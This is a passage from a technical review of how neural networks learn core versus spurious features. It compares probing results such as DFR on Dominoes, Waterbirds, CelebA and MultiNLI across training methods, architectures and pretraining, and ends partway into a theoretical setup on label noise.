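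Kirichenko and colleagues used three such datasets, known as Dominoes. The top half of each image is a 0 or a 1. The bottom half is a handwritten 7 or 9, a coat or dress from Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothing), or a car or truck, depending on the dataset. The bottom half defines the label, so it is the core feature, and the top half agrees with it in 95%, 99% or 100% of the training images. They trained a ResNet-20 from random weights, so its features could not have come from ImageNet pretraining. They measured worst-group accuracy on whole images, on images with the top half blacked out, and with a probe fitted to the representations of whole images from a group-balanced set. The table gives these accuracies as percentages.

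| Measurement | 7 or 9 | Coat or dress | Car or truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% correlation, whole image | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100% correlation, top half black | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100% correlation, probe | 99 | 90 | 62 |
| 99% correlation, whole image | 99 | 72 | 0 |
| 99% correlation, top half black | 99 | 78 | 62 |
| 99% correlation, probe | 99 | 94 | 81 |
| 95% correlation, whole image | 99 | 83 | 82 |
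| 95% correlation, top half black | 100 | 92 | 85 |
| 95% correlation, probe | 99 | 95 | 90 |
| Network trained and tested on bottom half alone | 100 | 97 | 90 |
| Probe on a network trained on the top digit alone | 92.5 | 92.1 | 61.4 |

When the two halves are perfectly correlated in training, the original networks fail completely on images whose halves disagree. The digit predicts the training labels as well as the bottom half does, and nothing in the data indicates which half is spurious. The networks learned the easier rule, which is scored as wrong on the test set.

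Blacking out the digit doesn't help them either, so the probe is needed. An empty top half can look like a 1, so a head that relies on the top half could call every blacked-out image a 1 and score 0% on the other class, however well the network represents the bottom half. The same kind of test succeeded on Waterbirds, which shows that the head uses the bird, because a grey background that shifts every score by the same amount could not have sorted the birds correctly. When the test fails, the head may be ignoring the bottom half, or the empty top half may be shifting the score by more than the bottom half can offset. The probe avoids this problem by discarding the old head, but that also means it can't show which explanation is correct.

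At 100% correlation the probe scores 99% on the 7s and 9s, 90% on clothing and 62% on vehicles, where guessing would give 50%. Kirichenko and colleagues conclude that the network still represents information about the core feature. Their own baseline weakens this conclusion for clothing and vehicles. They trained networks on the digits in the top half alone, then fitted a probe to predict the bottom half. These networks had no reason to learn about coats or cars, but the probe gets 92.1% on clothing and 61.4% on vehicles, about as much as it gets from networks trained on both halves. Filters for strokes and edges are apparently good enough to tell a coat from a dress. Training on both halves helps only with the 7s and 9s (99% against 92.5%). Kirichenko and colleagues report this comparison in their appendix and restrict the claim there to correlations below 100%.

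Below 100% correlation the evidence is much better. The clearest evidence is in the column for cars and trucks at 99%. On whole images the network gets 0% on its worst group, as it did at 100%. With the digit blacked out it reaches 62%, and the probe reaches 81%, about 20 points more than the network trained on digits alone would give. So a network without pretraining learned something about the core feature that its accuracy on whole images did not show. It still learned less than it could have, since a network trained on the bottom half alone reaches 90%.

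A second experiment shows the same decline in smaller steps. Kirichenko and colleagues sorted handwritten digits into five classes of two digits each, gave each class a typical colour, and trained a small convolutional network on them. They again used DFR as the probe.

| Share of digits in their class's typical colour | Original head, worst group | Probe, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 85.1 | 93.8 |
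| 90% | 66.0 | 92.6 |
| 95% | 40.8 | 91.6 |
| 99.5% | 0.0 | 80.4 |
| 100% | 0.0 | 77.3 |

A network trained on digits with unrelated colours scores 94.5%. The original head's accuracy collapses at a much lower correlation than the probe's, which falls by only about three points up to a correlation of 95%. The last two rows are harder to interpret. Alain and Bengio found that a probe can recognize digits with few errors even from the random layers of an untrained network, so a probe accuracy of 77.3% is not evidence that training taught this network about shape. Training on colour could just as easily have made the shapes harder to decode.

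### Whether the harder half is ignored

Shah and colleagues had described their networks as "completely invariant" to the harder feature. Their evidence came from a different kind of test, in which they replaced one half of each test image with the same half of a randomly drawn image, so that this half no longer had any relation to the label. They then recorded the accuracy, the AUC (how well the scores rank one class above the other) and the distribution of the scores.

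Accuracy and AUC could not have settled the question, as the earlier example of a head that computes c + 2s shows. Here c is the harder feature, s is the easy one, and both are +1 for trucks and −1 for cars. With matching halves, every truck scores 3 and every car scores −3. After the harder half is randomized, trucks score 3 or 1 and cars score −3 or −1. Every prediction is still correct and every truck still ranks above every car, so both measures stay perfect although the head uses c. The change is visible only in the scores, where half of the trucks have moved from 3 to 1.

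Shah and colleagues examined the scores of four image networks (MobileNetV2, GoogLeNet, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121) that reached 100% accuracy on the digit-and-vehicle images. When they randomized the digit half, the scores were randomly shuffled between the classes. Randomizing the vehicle half left the distribution of scores essentially unchanged. If the scores had responded to whether the vehicle was a car or a truck, the distribution would have spread, as in the example. So these heads seem to be the type that ignores the core feature. That feature was not too hard to learn, since a GoogLeNet trained on the vehicles alone reached 95.4% accuracy.

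Kirichenko and colleagues write that these findings do not contradict theirs, since Shah and colleagues considered only perfect correlation and only accuracy on the original test data. In their introduction, however, they present the learning of core features as "contrary to recent findings", including those of Shah and colleagues. The two results are compatible, because Shah and colleagues studied what the model's output depends on, while Kirichenko and colleagues studied what a new classifier can extract. But Kirichenko and colleagues describe the earlier work too narrowly, both in the correlations it considered and in what it measured. Shah and colleagues measured scores as well as accuracy, and those measurements bear on which features the model uses, which the probe does not measure.

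They also tried a synthetic dataset in which the easy feature was imperfect. Each example is a list of 50 numbers. The first number predicts the label correctly 95% of the time with a single threshold. Each of the others predicts it perfectly, but only with six thresholds, because positive and negative examples alternate in seven bands. Fully connected networks trained on these data reached 94% to 95% accuracy on test examples and fell to chance when the first number was randomized. They classified at least 98% of their training examples correctly, which suggests that they memorized many of the exceptions. When trained without the first number, the same networks learned the bands and reached 100%. So exceptions to the easy rule in the training data do not guarantee that a network will learn the harder one.

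Shah and colleagues also prove a theorem for a simpler case, in which one input is linearly related to the label, a second has three bands and the rest are noise. They train a network with one hidden layer and fixed output weights by gradient descent. After a few steps, the weights on the linear input are larger than those on the banded input by a factor of roughly the square root of the number of inputs, and the weights on the banded input have hardly moved from their random starting values. Because the output weights are fixed, the network neglects the banded input in its hidden layer, which is the representation. A probe might still extract something about the banded input, but little of that would be due to training. The Dominoes results for clothing and vehicles at 100% correlation look similar.

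### Two neighbouring results

Two other groups reached similar conclusions about the last layer in different settings. The first, Menon, Rawat and Kumar (2021), studied networks with far more parameters than training examples in *Overparameterisation and Worst-Case Generalisation*. Such networks tend to have low average error but high error on small subgroups, and Menon and colleagues asked whether the networks' size was the cause. They measured worst-subgroup error after two corrections to a trained network. One refits the classification layer on the learned representation, as DFR does. The other keeps all the weights fixed and moves the threshold for choosing one class over another. Both reduced the error, and Menon and colleagues concluded that such networks don't need to be trained differently.

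The threshold result is more informative about the original head than refitting because, like rescaling in the long-tailed case, moving the threshold adds no new reading of the representation. It also has a limit that refitting lacks. With the head c + 2s on Waterbirds, where +1 stands for a waterbird in c and for water in s, a waterbird on land scores −1 and a landbird on water scores +1. Any threshold low enough to classify the first as a waterbird does the same to the second, so at least one of the two groups is always entirely wrong. Moving the threshold can help only where the original scores already rank minority examples on the correct side of examples from the other class, and where it does help, the head was already using the core feature.

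Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022), in *Domain-Adjusted Regression*, studied domain generalization at the same time as Kirichenko and colleagues were doing their work. In domain generalization, a network trains on several domains, such as different visual styles, and must then classify images from a domain it has never seen. In Waterbirds, by contrast, every group appears in training, though some are rare. Rosenfeld and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 with ERM on the training domains of the DomainBed benchmarks. They then froze the representation and fitted a new linear classifier to examples from all domains, including the test domain. They call this "cheating" because a real user would have no labels from the new domain, but they tested the classifier on images they had not used to fit it.

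Accuracy on the new domain rose by about 10 to 15 points over the best existing methods. It usually came close to the accuracy of a whole network trained on all domains, though in a few domains the gap was about 5 points. Rosenfeld and colleagues infer that the features are already good enough and that the main obstacle is finding a robust linear classifier.

To test where the features came from, they then fitted the same cheating classifier to a pretrained network without any fine-tuning, and the results were no longer reliably good. Fine-tuning on the training domains must therefore have contributed something that carries over to unseen ones. The corresponding comparison for DFR on Waterbirds gives weaker evidence that fine-tuning contributes, because the pretrained features do well there by themselves.

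Rosenfeld and colleagues measured average accuracy in a new domain, using a probe trained with labels from that domain. This gives a lower bound on the accuracy that the ERM features allow, but does not show whether anyone could find such a classifier without the labels. The experiment does not use the original head, so it cannot show whether that head gave the useful features no weight or gave other features more. Rosenfeld and colleagues also do not claim that the features correspond to anything meaningful in the images. They note that a representation can suffice for the task without meaningful features, and that learning such features may require training the whole system together.

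## Architecture, pretraining and balancing compared

The networks in the last section differed in training data, starting weights and architecture at once, so their probe scores cannot show which of these choices gave them good features. Izmailov and colleagues fitted the same kind of probe, DFR, to held-out data in the same way for nearly every network, and varied the training method, architecture, pretraining and regularization.

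### Six datasets

| Dataset | Task | Spurious feature | Standard network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Background | ResNet-50 |
| CelebA | Blond or not | Gender (94% of the blond people are women) | ResNet-50 |
| WILDS-FMOW | Land use or building type in a satellite image, 62 classes | Region of the world | ResNet-50 |
| CXR-14 | Collapsed lung in a chest X-ray | Chest drain, a treatment for the condition | DenseNet-121 |
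| MultiNLI | Contradiction, entailment or neither | Negation words in the second sentence | BERT |
| CivilComments | Toxic comment or not | Mention of gender, sexuality, race or religion | BERT |

The image networks started from ImageNet weights and BERT, a language model, from pretraining on text.

The satellite and X-ray datasets are structured differently from Waterbirds. In the satellite data, the groups are regions, and the worst-group score is the accuracy in the worst region. Europe accounts for 45% of the training images and Africa for 2%. The training images date from before 2016, while the validation and test images date from 2016 and 2017. A probe fitted to validation images therefore corrects for both the change in date and the shortage of African images, and its gain combines both effects.

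The X-ray data has no images of patients with a drain but no collapsed lung, so a set with equal numbers from every combination is impossible. Izmailov and colleagues instead fitted the regression to all the validation images. Because 95% of the training images show no collapsed lung, they also replaced worst-group accuracy with a worst-group AUC. This is the lower of two AUCs, one for separating images without a collapsed lung from those with a collapsed lung and a drain, and the other for separating them from those with a collapsed lung and no drain.

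### Training methods under the same probe

They compared ERM with class-balanced sampling, group-balanced sampling and Group DRO, which looks for the network parameters that minimize

max over groups g of [ average loss on group g + C/√n_g ].

Here n_g is the number of training examples in group g. The constant C adds most to the smallest groups, whose training loss is the least reliable guide to performance on new examples. Izmailov and colleagues used worst-group accuracy on validation data to tune Group DRO's C, learning rate and weight decay and to pick the best epoch. They did no such tuning for ERM, so the comparison favours Group DRO.

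The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent (AUC for the X-rays), first with the network's own head and then after the probe.

| Dataset | ERM, own head | ERM, probed | Group DRO, own head | Group DRO, probed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 68.9 | 91.1 | 90.7 | 89.9 |
| CelebA | 44.0 | 89.4 | 90.6 | 91.1 |
| Satellite images | 31.4 | 41.6 | 33.1 | 42.5 |
| Chest X-rays | 68.8 | 71.6 | – | – |
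| MultiNLI | 67.5 | 72.6 | 73.5 | 73.3 |
| CivilComments | 61.0 | 78.8 | 80.4 | 77.3 |

(In their main text, Izmailov and colleagues give the two own-head scores on Waterbirds as 68.8% and 90.6%. Group DRO could not run on the X-rays, whose training images have no group labels.)

The probe replaces every head with one fitted by the same procedure to the same images, so any remaining difference should come from the representations. On Waterbirds, Group DRO leads ERM by 21.8 points with the original heads and trails it by 1.2 points with the refitted ones. On CelebA, its lead shrinks from 46.6 points to 1.7. If Group DRO had taught the network to represent birds or hair colour much better, a new head on its features would have kept most of the lead.

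The same holds for the other balancing methods. On each dataset, the best probed result among them exceeds the probed ERM result by 0.2 to 1.7 points. The probed ERM scores had a standard deviation of 0.3 to 0.9 points over three runs, and picking the best of several methods biases the comparison towards balancing.

Results from late in training also support this reading. By the last epoch, Group DRO's own worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds had fallen from 90.7% to 68.5%, but its probed accuracy had fallen only from 89.9% to 88.2%, so most of the damage was in the last layer, which a refit can replace.

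Part of what the probe corrects is class imbalance, as in the long-tailed datasets. About 11% of the CivilComments training examples are toxic. Class-balanced sampling, stopped at its best validation epoch, reached 78.9% there with the network's own head. This matched probed ERM and required no training labels for identity mentions. On MultiNLI, whose classes are already equal in size, class-balanced sampling scored 68.0% against 67.5% for ERM. Hill and colleagues found that a refit does not improve on ERM if its held-out data have the same group balance as the training data.

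### Why the best Group DRO runs gain nothing

Izmailov and colleagues could run Group DRO on five datasets. On four of them, probing its best epoch changed worst-group accuracy by −3.1 to +0.5 points. On the fifth, the satellite images, Group DRO gained 9.4 points and ERM gained 10.2. Izmailov and colleagues attribute Group DRO's gain to the difference in dates.

Group DRO and the balanced refit change a head's weights in nearly the same way. The head in the earlier example computes c + 2s, where c is the core feature and s the spurious one. It gets every minority example wrong, so the minority groups have the highest loss and Group DRO trains on them. This raises the weight on c and lowers the weight on s until no group's loss is much higher than the others'. A balanced regression on the same features would then find roughly the weights the head already has. ERM doesn't make this correction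 because the minority groups contribute so little to its average loss.

The CivilComments results also show an error in the probe. Group DRO's own head reached 80.4%, and refitting it with DFR reduced that to 77.3%. Both heads are linear and use the same representation, so the probe understated what the representation supports by at least three points. Izmailov and colleagues acknowledge that DFR does not always find the best linear classifier. A probe with errors this large cannot rank training methods that are one or two points apart, but it can still rule out large differences. Even if we score each representation by the better of its two heads, Group DRO leads ERM on CivilComments by only 1.6 points.

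### Comparing 236 base networks

Izmailov and colleagues next kept ERM as the training method and varied the network. They trained 78 networks on Waterbirds, 78 on CelebA, 40 on the satellite images and 40 on the X-rays. The networks ranged from AlexNet, a 2012 design, through many ResNets to vision transformers and ConvNeXt, a recent convolutional network. Some were pretrained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, some on a larger version with about 22,000, and some without labels.

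For each network they plotted worst-group accuracy after the probe against ordinary accuracy, which was measured with the network's own head and averaged with the group proportions of the training data. The points lie close to a straight line on Waterbirds, CelebA and the satellite images. The slope is 3.9 on Waterbirds and 4.6 on CelebA, so on these datasets a network with one more point of ordinary accuracy tends to have about four more points of probed worst-group accuracy. The line accounts for almost all the variation between networks on those two datasets (r² rounds to 1.0) and for about 80% on the satellite images, where the slope is 0.8.

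This is less surprising than it looks, because spurious features raise ordinary accuracy only up to a point. On Waterbirds, a network that classifies by background alone gets 95% of images right. On CelebA, always answering "not blond", regardless of the person's gender, is right for 85% of training images. The networks in these plots differ in the last few points of accuracy, which require information about the bird or the hair.

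A network's worst-group accuracy with its own head follows ordinary accuracy much less closely. On Waterbirds, many networks score around 20% on the worst group, whatever their ordinary accuracy. On CelebA, the best own-head result is 51%, from a ResNet-101 with 95.45% ordinary accuracy, although a ConvNeXt XLarge has 96.2% ordinary accuracy. Choosing between these two by own-head worst-group accuracy would favor the ResNet-101, which has the poorer features.

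The ordering is the same for four language models on MultiNLI, including BERT and the more recent DeBERTa. The last row shows the worst-group accuracy of a second probe that predicts whether the sentence pair contains a negation.

| Measurement | BERT-Base | BERT-Large | DeBERTa-Base | DeBERTa-Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accuracy | 82.3 | 84.6 | 88.9 | 90.2 |
| Worst group, own head | 66.1 | 70.6 | 80.4 | 81.2 |
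| Worst group, probed | 73.8 | 76.6 | 82.3 | 84.8 |
| Negation, probed | 83.6 | 79.0 | 80.2 | 68.3 |

Moving from BERT-Base to DeBERTa-Large raises probed accuracy by 11 points, while no change of training method in the earlier comparison raised it by as much as two. A refit also improves the better networks less (3.6 points for DeBERTa-Large against 7.7 for BERT-Base), and the negation is hardest to decode from the best of them.

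The chest X-rays are an exception. Their fitted line has a slope of 0.4 and accounts for only about 20% of the variation. Izmailov and colleagues found that the probe often failed to improve these networks, and suggest that the original heads already weight the features well. This is plausible because a drain never appears in an X-ray without a collapsed lung, so a head that treats the drain as evidence of a collapsed lung makes no errors as a result, which leaves little for a new head to correct. On Waterbirds, by contrast, giving weight to the background pushes minority images towards the wrong class.

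The measurements are also weaker on the X-rays. The probe's training set was unbalanced and contained only 204 collapsed lungs without a drain. A network that gets better at spotting drains improves its ordinary AUC without getting better at the images that usually determine the worst-group score.

These plots do not separate architecture from pretraining, because the networks' size, design and pretraining data varied together. Ghosal, Ming and Li had reported that vision transformers are more robust than convolutional networks, with one transformer reaching 89.3% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. Izmailov and colleagues reached 88.9% with ConvNeXt Large, a convolutional network pretrained on the 22,000-class ImageNet, and saw no qualitative difference between the two families. They add that their default settings worked poorly for some of the transformers.

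### Starting weights, weight decay and augmentation

To test pretraining more cleanly, they used ResNet-50 throughout and changed only the starting weights before ERM training on each dataset. Three sets of weights came from self-supervised methods (DINO, SimCLR and Barlow Twins), which train a network to produce similar representations for altered copies of the same image. The table gives the worst-group score from the linear probe.

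| Starting weights | Waterbirds | CelebA | Satellite images | Chest X-rays (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 56 | 86 | 28 | 69 |
| ImageNet, supervised | 94 | 88 | 44 | 73 |
| ImageNet, DINO | 89 | 89 | 40 | 74 |
| ImageNet, SimCLR | 85 | 89 | 41 | 72 |
| ImageNet, Barlow Twins | 88 | 87 | 45 | 68 |

Izmailov and colleagues conclude that supervised pretraining is the best choice and that the self-supervised methods are close. I would draw a narrower conclusion, because supervised weights have a clear lead only on Waterbirds, and ImageNet's labels distinguish many kinds of bird. On each of the other datasets, at least one self-supervised method does as well or slightly better.

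The drop in accuracy from using random weights varies far more. It is 38 points on Waterbirds, 16 on the satellite images and only two on CelebA. The resulting 56% on Waterbirds is little better than chance. CelebA has about 34 times as many training images as Waterbirds, which probably explains much of the difference.

Regularization mattered much less. Weight decay shrinks all the weights slightly at each training step. On CelebA, networks trained without it had the lowest own-head worst-group accuracy, about five points below the best setting, but the highest probed accuracy. Decay made the head rely less on gender but did not improve the features. Among the image datasets, some decay seemed necessary for the best features only on the satellite images. On MultiNLI, a decay of 1 lowered BERT's own-head worst-group accuracy from 66.1% to 63.2% but raised its probed accuracy from 73.8% to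 74.6%. A decay of 10 cut probed accuracy to 39.9%, so strong decay can damage the representation. Training length also made little difference: five epochs or fewer gave nearly the best probed accuracy on every dataset.

AugMix, which blends several distorted copies of each image, was the most consistent augmentation method. Its gains over no augmentation were small on every dataset except the X-rays. MixUp, which averages pairs of images and their labels, helped slightly on Waterbirds and CelebA but lowered probed accuracy on the satellite images from 42% to 30%.

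Random Erasing, which greys out a random rectangle of the image, hurt performance on Waterbirds. Izmailov and colleagues suspect that the rectangle is more likely to hide a whole bird than a whole background, which would teach the network to rely on the background. As evidence, they report that the background could be decoded with 91.8% worst-group accuracy after Random Erasing, compared with 91.4% without augmentation. The standard deviation without augmentation was 0.5, so the difference could easily be chance.

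### Probing before any training on the task

All of these networks except the randomly initialized ones were pretrained on ImageNet or a large body of text, so Izmailov and colleagues also probed the starting weights.

The standard ResNet-50 scored 88.2% on Waterbirds. Its representation had never changed in response to a Waterbirds image, and only the new head had seen any, a few hundred from the validation set. After ERM on the training set, the probe gave 92.9%. The gain of 4.7 points is modest and also uncertain, since the same kind of network scored anywhere from 89% to 94% after training in the paper's other experiments. A ConvNeXt Large with weights from the 22,000-class ImageNet, which includes many of the Waterbirds species, went from 94.0% to 94.3%. (The 97.2% that Izmailov and colleagues report as their best result on Waterbirds comes from another ConvNeXt Large, which had trained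 further on the 1,000-class ImageNet.)

On Waterbirds, probed ERM and probed Group DRO both scored about 90%, but a network trained with neither method already scored 88.2%. We would expect this agreement if both methods mostly leave the ImageNet features unchanged, so it is poor evidence that ERM learns to represent birds despite the misleading backgrounds. Izmailov and colleagues advise against using Waterbirds as a primary measure of feature learning, particularly with large-scale pretraining.

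On CelebA, the satellite images and the X-rays, every network tested had a higher probed score after training on the task. Pretraining still accounts for much of the score on CelebA, since a ConvNeXt XLarge reached 88.3% before training on any CelebA images, and the best network of any kind reached 92.2% after training on them.

Training had a less predictable effect on the spurious features. Gender became harder to decode in many of the networks during training on CelebA, although ERM does nothing to discourage its use. Waterbirds backgrounds and satellite regions showed no consistent trend.

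MultiNLI is the clearest case of features that appear during task training:

| Probed feature | BERT-Base | BERT-Large | DeBERTa-Base | DeBERTa-Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core, before training | 37.4 | 34.4 | 58.5 | 61.8 |
| Core, after training | 73.8 | 76.6 | 82.3 | 84.8 |
| Negation, before training | 69.9 | 57.6 | 77 | 66.4 |
| Negation, after training | 83.6 | 81 | 80 | 68.3 |

Before ERM training, a linear probe on either BERT model predicted the relation between the two sentences barely better than guessing, which gives 33% with three classes. The information may still have been elsewhere in the network, since the probe reads only the vector that the head uses. ERM made this core feature decodable from that vector, even though negation words offered a shortcut in the data. Negation also became easier to decode, by almost 14 points for BERT-Base but only two for DeBERTa-Large.

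### Newer backbones

Most work on this question still uses ResNet-50 and BERT, but several papers from 2026 make it possible to repeat part of the comparison with stronger pretrained networks. In *$A^2$*, Rammohan, Ha and Vondrick (2026) fitted classifiers to DINOv2, a family of vision transformers pretrained without labels. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent for the smallest and largest DINOv2 models. The plain probe is a logistic regression fitted to frozen features without group balancing.

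| Benchmark | Small (21 million weights), plain | Small, DFR | Giant (1.1 billion weights), plain | Giant, DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.7 | 90.4 | 92.8 | 96.4 |
| Spawrious, many-to-many | 25.0 | 49.9 | 52.4 | 73.9 |
| MetaShift, cat or dog | 56.0 | 54.5 | 76.8 | 74.2 |

On Waterbirds, the small network shows the same pattern as ResNet-50: a head fitted to the skewed data scores almost 18 points below one fitted to balanced data. For the giant network the gap is under four points, because its features are good enough that even a badly chosen training set does little harm. Spawrious, a benchmark with deliberately strong spurious correlations, is much harder for both networks, so high scores on Waterbirds do not carry over to every dataset of this kind. On cat or dog, the balanced refit does not help at all.

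Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, tested CLIP and SigLIP 2, a more recent network of the same image-text kind. On Waterbirds, a plain linear probe on the frozen networks reached a worst-group accuracy of 61.6% for CLIP and 67.4% for SigLIP 2. Fine-tuning all the weights by ERM raised this to 72.6% and 70.3%, and DFR reached 91.3% and 92.2%. The plain probes failed in much the same way as networks trained end to end, even though their features had never adapted to Waterbirds. So the data a head is fitted to can be enough to make it favour the background, without joint training of head and features.

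They also measured how far these networks represent a scene as the sum of its parts, the property that Kirichenko and colleagues found in class scores. They pasted objects onto backgrounds and computed the cosine between the composite's representation and the sum of the object's and background's representations. SigLIP 2 scored about 0.9, CLIP about 0.8, supervised ImageNet transformers 0.72 to 0.75 and DINOv2 about 0.65. The researchers infer that image-text training keeps the background strongly represented. But they also note that the representations of natural images all lie in a narrow cone. Any two of them are therefore fairly similar, and some of the high scores may come from that alone.

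Zaazou and Thomas's second task was to classify the gender of people pasted into stereotyped settings, with women in kitchens and men on construction sites in 95% of the training images. DFR reached 66.8% for CLIP and 71.4% for SigLIP 2. They then trained the networks to give the same object the same representation on many random backgrounds, and fitted a plain probe to the skewed data. This reached 75.7% for CLIP and 75.8% for SigLIP 2. Izmailov and colleagues had left open whether any method could improve much on the features that ERM learns for a given network, and here the gain for CLIP was about nine points. Most of that gain came from the extra images, since a control trained on the same composites with ordinary class labels reached 73.8% for CLIP and 76.2% for SigLIP 2.

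*The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024) studied full fine-tuning of pretrained networks of increasing size and found that scale generally raised worst-group accuracy only when combined with suitable class balancing. On imbalanced data, or with the wrong balancing method, larger networks could do worse. These scores come from the networks' own heads, and the features can improve with scale while the head still reflects the class frequencies of its training data. The results are therefore compatible with the linear trends that Izmailov and colleagues found after probing.

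*Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) also directly compares ImageNet features with task-trained ones on Waterbirds, though it does not probe them. Its method uses a separate network's features to decide how much each training example should count. The resulting classifier reached 90.9% accuracy on the worst group with features from an ImageNet ResNet-50, and 91.0% with features from a ResNet-50 trained on Waterbirds for 300 epochs.

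### Dividing the credit

Two of the datasets have enough measurements to compare pretraining alone, task training alone and both together, with the same architecture throughout. The figures are probed worst-group accuracy in percent.

| Dataset and network | Pretraining only | ERM on the task only | Both | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | 88.2 | 56 | 92.9 | 50 |
| MultiNLI, BERT-Base | 37.4 | 45.4 | 73.8 | 33 |

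On Waterbirds, nearly all the bird information that a linear probe can read comes from ImageNet pretraining. ERM on the training set alone produced almost none of it, and ERM on top of ImageNet features added a few points at most. The Waterbirds result of Kirichenko and colleagues therefore supports only the claim that ERM preserves features the network already had, which is weaker than their claim that ERM learns the core features. Their Dominoes networks are better evidence for learning under a spurious correlation because they started from random weights.

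On MultiNLI, the probe's gain over guessing cannot be divided between pretraining and task training in this way. Pretraining alone lifts the probe about four points above guessing and task training alone about twelve, but together they lift it about forty. BERT's pretraining evidently prepares the network to learn the relation between two sentences without making that relation linearly readable, and ERM then makes it readable. Here it is fair to say that ERM, starting from a pretrained network, learned the core feature.

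CelebA differs from both. When probed after training, a ResNet-50 reached 86% if it had started from random weights and 88% if it had started from ImageNet weights. With this many portraits, ERM could learn hair colour without pretraining, even though blond men made up less than 1% of the images. On the satellite images, ERM reached 28% from random weights and 44% from ImageNet weights, and every pretrained network also improved with task training, so pretraining and task training both contributed.

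## When training weakens the core feature

On most of the datasets that Izmailov and colleagues probed, ERM left the core feature about as easy to decode as it was in the pretrained network, or made it easier. Training does not always do this. Full fine-tuning seemed to damage CLIP's features for rare classes, and at perfect correlation the Dominoes networks represented clothing and vehicles no better than networks that had seen only digits. Whether a feature counts as weakened also depends on the comparison. A feature can be at least as easy to decode as it was in the starting network, yet harder to decode than in a network trained on data without the spurious correlation.

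### Shape, texture and colour

Researchers don't control how strongly each feature in a photograph correlates with the label, so Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, generated images whose features they could set individually. Each image in their Trifeature dataset shows one of ten shapes, with one of ten textures, in one of ten colours, at a random position and angle. Each image in a second dataset, Navon, shows a large letter made of small copies of another letter, with the large letter as the shape and the small one as the texture. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 to classify the images by a single feature. The validation images always combined that feature with values of another feature that were missing from training, such as new shapes in a colour task.

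Next they froze each network and fitted linear probes for every feature, on images in which the features were unrelated to each other. They tried 36 combinations of learning rate and weight decay for each probe and kept the best, so a low score is unlikely to reflect a badly tuned probe.

They also probed the same networks before training. Colour was perfectly decodable from the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet and from an untrained ResNet-50. Shape was less decodable and texture least, but all three were well above the 14.3% chance level for seven classes. For the Navon letters, where chance is 4.3%, probes for both shape and texture scored above 60% on the untrained AlexNet and about 25% on the untrained ResNet-50. Alain and Bengio had found a similar effect with digits.

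Training made the feature that the network had to classify easier to decode, unless a probe could already decode it perfectly. It made the other features harder to decode, though they stayed above chance. In AlexNet, these irrelevant features were easiest to decode from the last convolutional layer and became harder to decode in each later layer. The architecture may explain part of that decline, since Hermann and Lampinen had narrowed AlexNet's later layers to 29 units for the Trifeature images, which leaves little room for information the task does not need. But irrelevant features also became harder to decode in the 2,048-unit layer just before ResNet-50's head.

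A network can lose an irrelevant feature without doing worse on the task. To test whether networks also lose useful features, Hermann and Lampinen made each of two features predict the label perfectly, for example by giving every triangle one colour and every trapezoid another. A network could then use either feature or both. In both AlexNet and ResNet-50, colour ended up much more decodable than shape, and shape much more decodable than texture, the same order as in the untrained networks. The less decodable feature sometimes became less decodable than it was before training, even though it predicted every label. This happened to shape in ResNet-50's last layer before the head, and to shape and texture in some of AlexNet's upper layers.

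When two features both predict the label perfectly, as in Dominoes at 100% correlation, the data don't determine which is the core feature. In another experiment, one feature always predicted the label and a second matched it in 10% to 90% of the images, so the first corresponds to a core feature and the second to a spurious one. Training always made the first feature more decodable. It generally left the second unchanged or made it less decodable, by about the same amount whether the match was rare or common, and made it slightly more decodable only at 90%. This favours the view that ERM learns core features, but all of these core features were free of noise and at least partly decodable before training.

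### An easy feature against an XOR

For a harder test, Hermann and Lampinen replaced images with lists of 32 zeros and ones. The first 16 entries carry an easy feature, which a single linear layer can compute. The other 16 carry a difficult feature, which is whether the first two of them differ (XOR). No linear layer can compute XOR, because neither entry alone gives any information about the answer.

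To make each example, the researchers picked a label and generated the two halves of the example separately. For each half, they flipped the label with some probability, then drew the half at random from the lists that fit the result. The difficult feature agreed with the label 90% of the time in every condition, while the easy one agreed between 50% and 100% of the time, depending on the condition. They trained a five-layer network on 256 examples. To measure how much the network used one feature, they tested it on data in which the other feature no longer predicted the label. They also fitted probes to the last hidden layer.

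In one condition, the easy feature is right 80% of the time. The flips are independent, so the difficult feature gives odds of 9 to 1 for its label and the easy one gives odds of 4 to 1. The best rule therefore follows the difficult feature whenever the two disagree, and is right 90% of the time. Yet the trained networks depended more on the easy feature. Lack of data cannot explain this. Across 256 examples, the XOR of the correct two entries agrees with the label about 230 times, while the XOR of an unrelated pair agrees about 128 times, give or take 8, so a search over all pairs would have found the rule that gradient descent missed.

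The probes found the difficult feature only in networks whose output depended on it. A nonlinear decoder with 64 hidden units, fitted to 2,048 examples, did only slightly better than a linear one, so the other networks were not simply encoding the feature in a form that a linear probe cannot read. Single entries from the difficult half could still be decoded with about 80% accuracy even when that half was not predictive. This helps little in recovering the feature, because the XOR of two entries, each decoded with 80% accuracy and independent errors, is correct only 68% of the time.

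The easy feature remained decodable with fairly high accuracy even when it had no relation to the label, and a probe could decode it from an untrained network with about 75% accuracy. In this experiment, "encoded but unused" therefore describes the easy feature but not the difficult one. When an easier feature displaced the difficult one from the output, the difficult one disappeared from the representation too, so a new head could not have recovered it. However, the networks and the training set were very small, and the difficult feature might have survived with more data.

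### Noise in the labels

Every label in Waterbirds follows from the bird. Ye, Zou and Zhang (2023), in *Freeze then Train*, studied what happens when the core feature predicts the label imperfectly. In their theoretical setting the label is a number,

y = x₁β + ε_core,

where x₁ holds the core inputs, β is a fixed vector of length 1 and ε_core is random noise with standard deviation η_core. The spurious inputs are

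x₂ = yγ + ε_spu in training, and x₂ = ε_spu at test,

with another fixed vector γ and noise of size η_spu. At test time the spurious inputs contain nothing but noise. The network is f(x) = xWb, where W computes the representation and b is the head. Ye and colleagues train both on unlimited data by gradient descent with infinitely small steps, then refit b on test data, much as DFR does. They assume that the core signal varies more than either noise.

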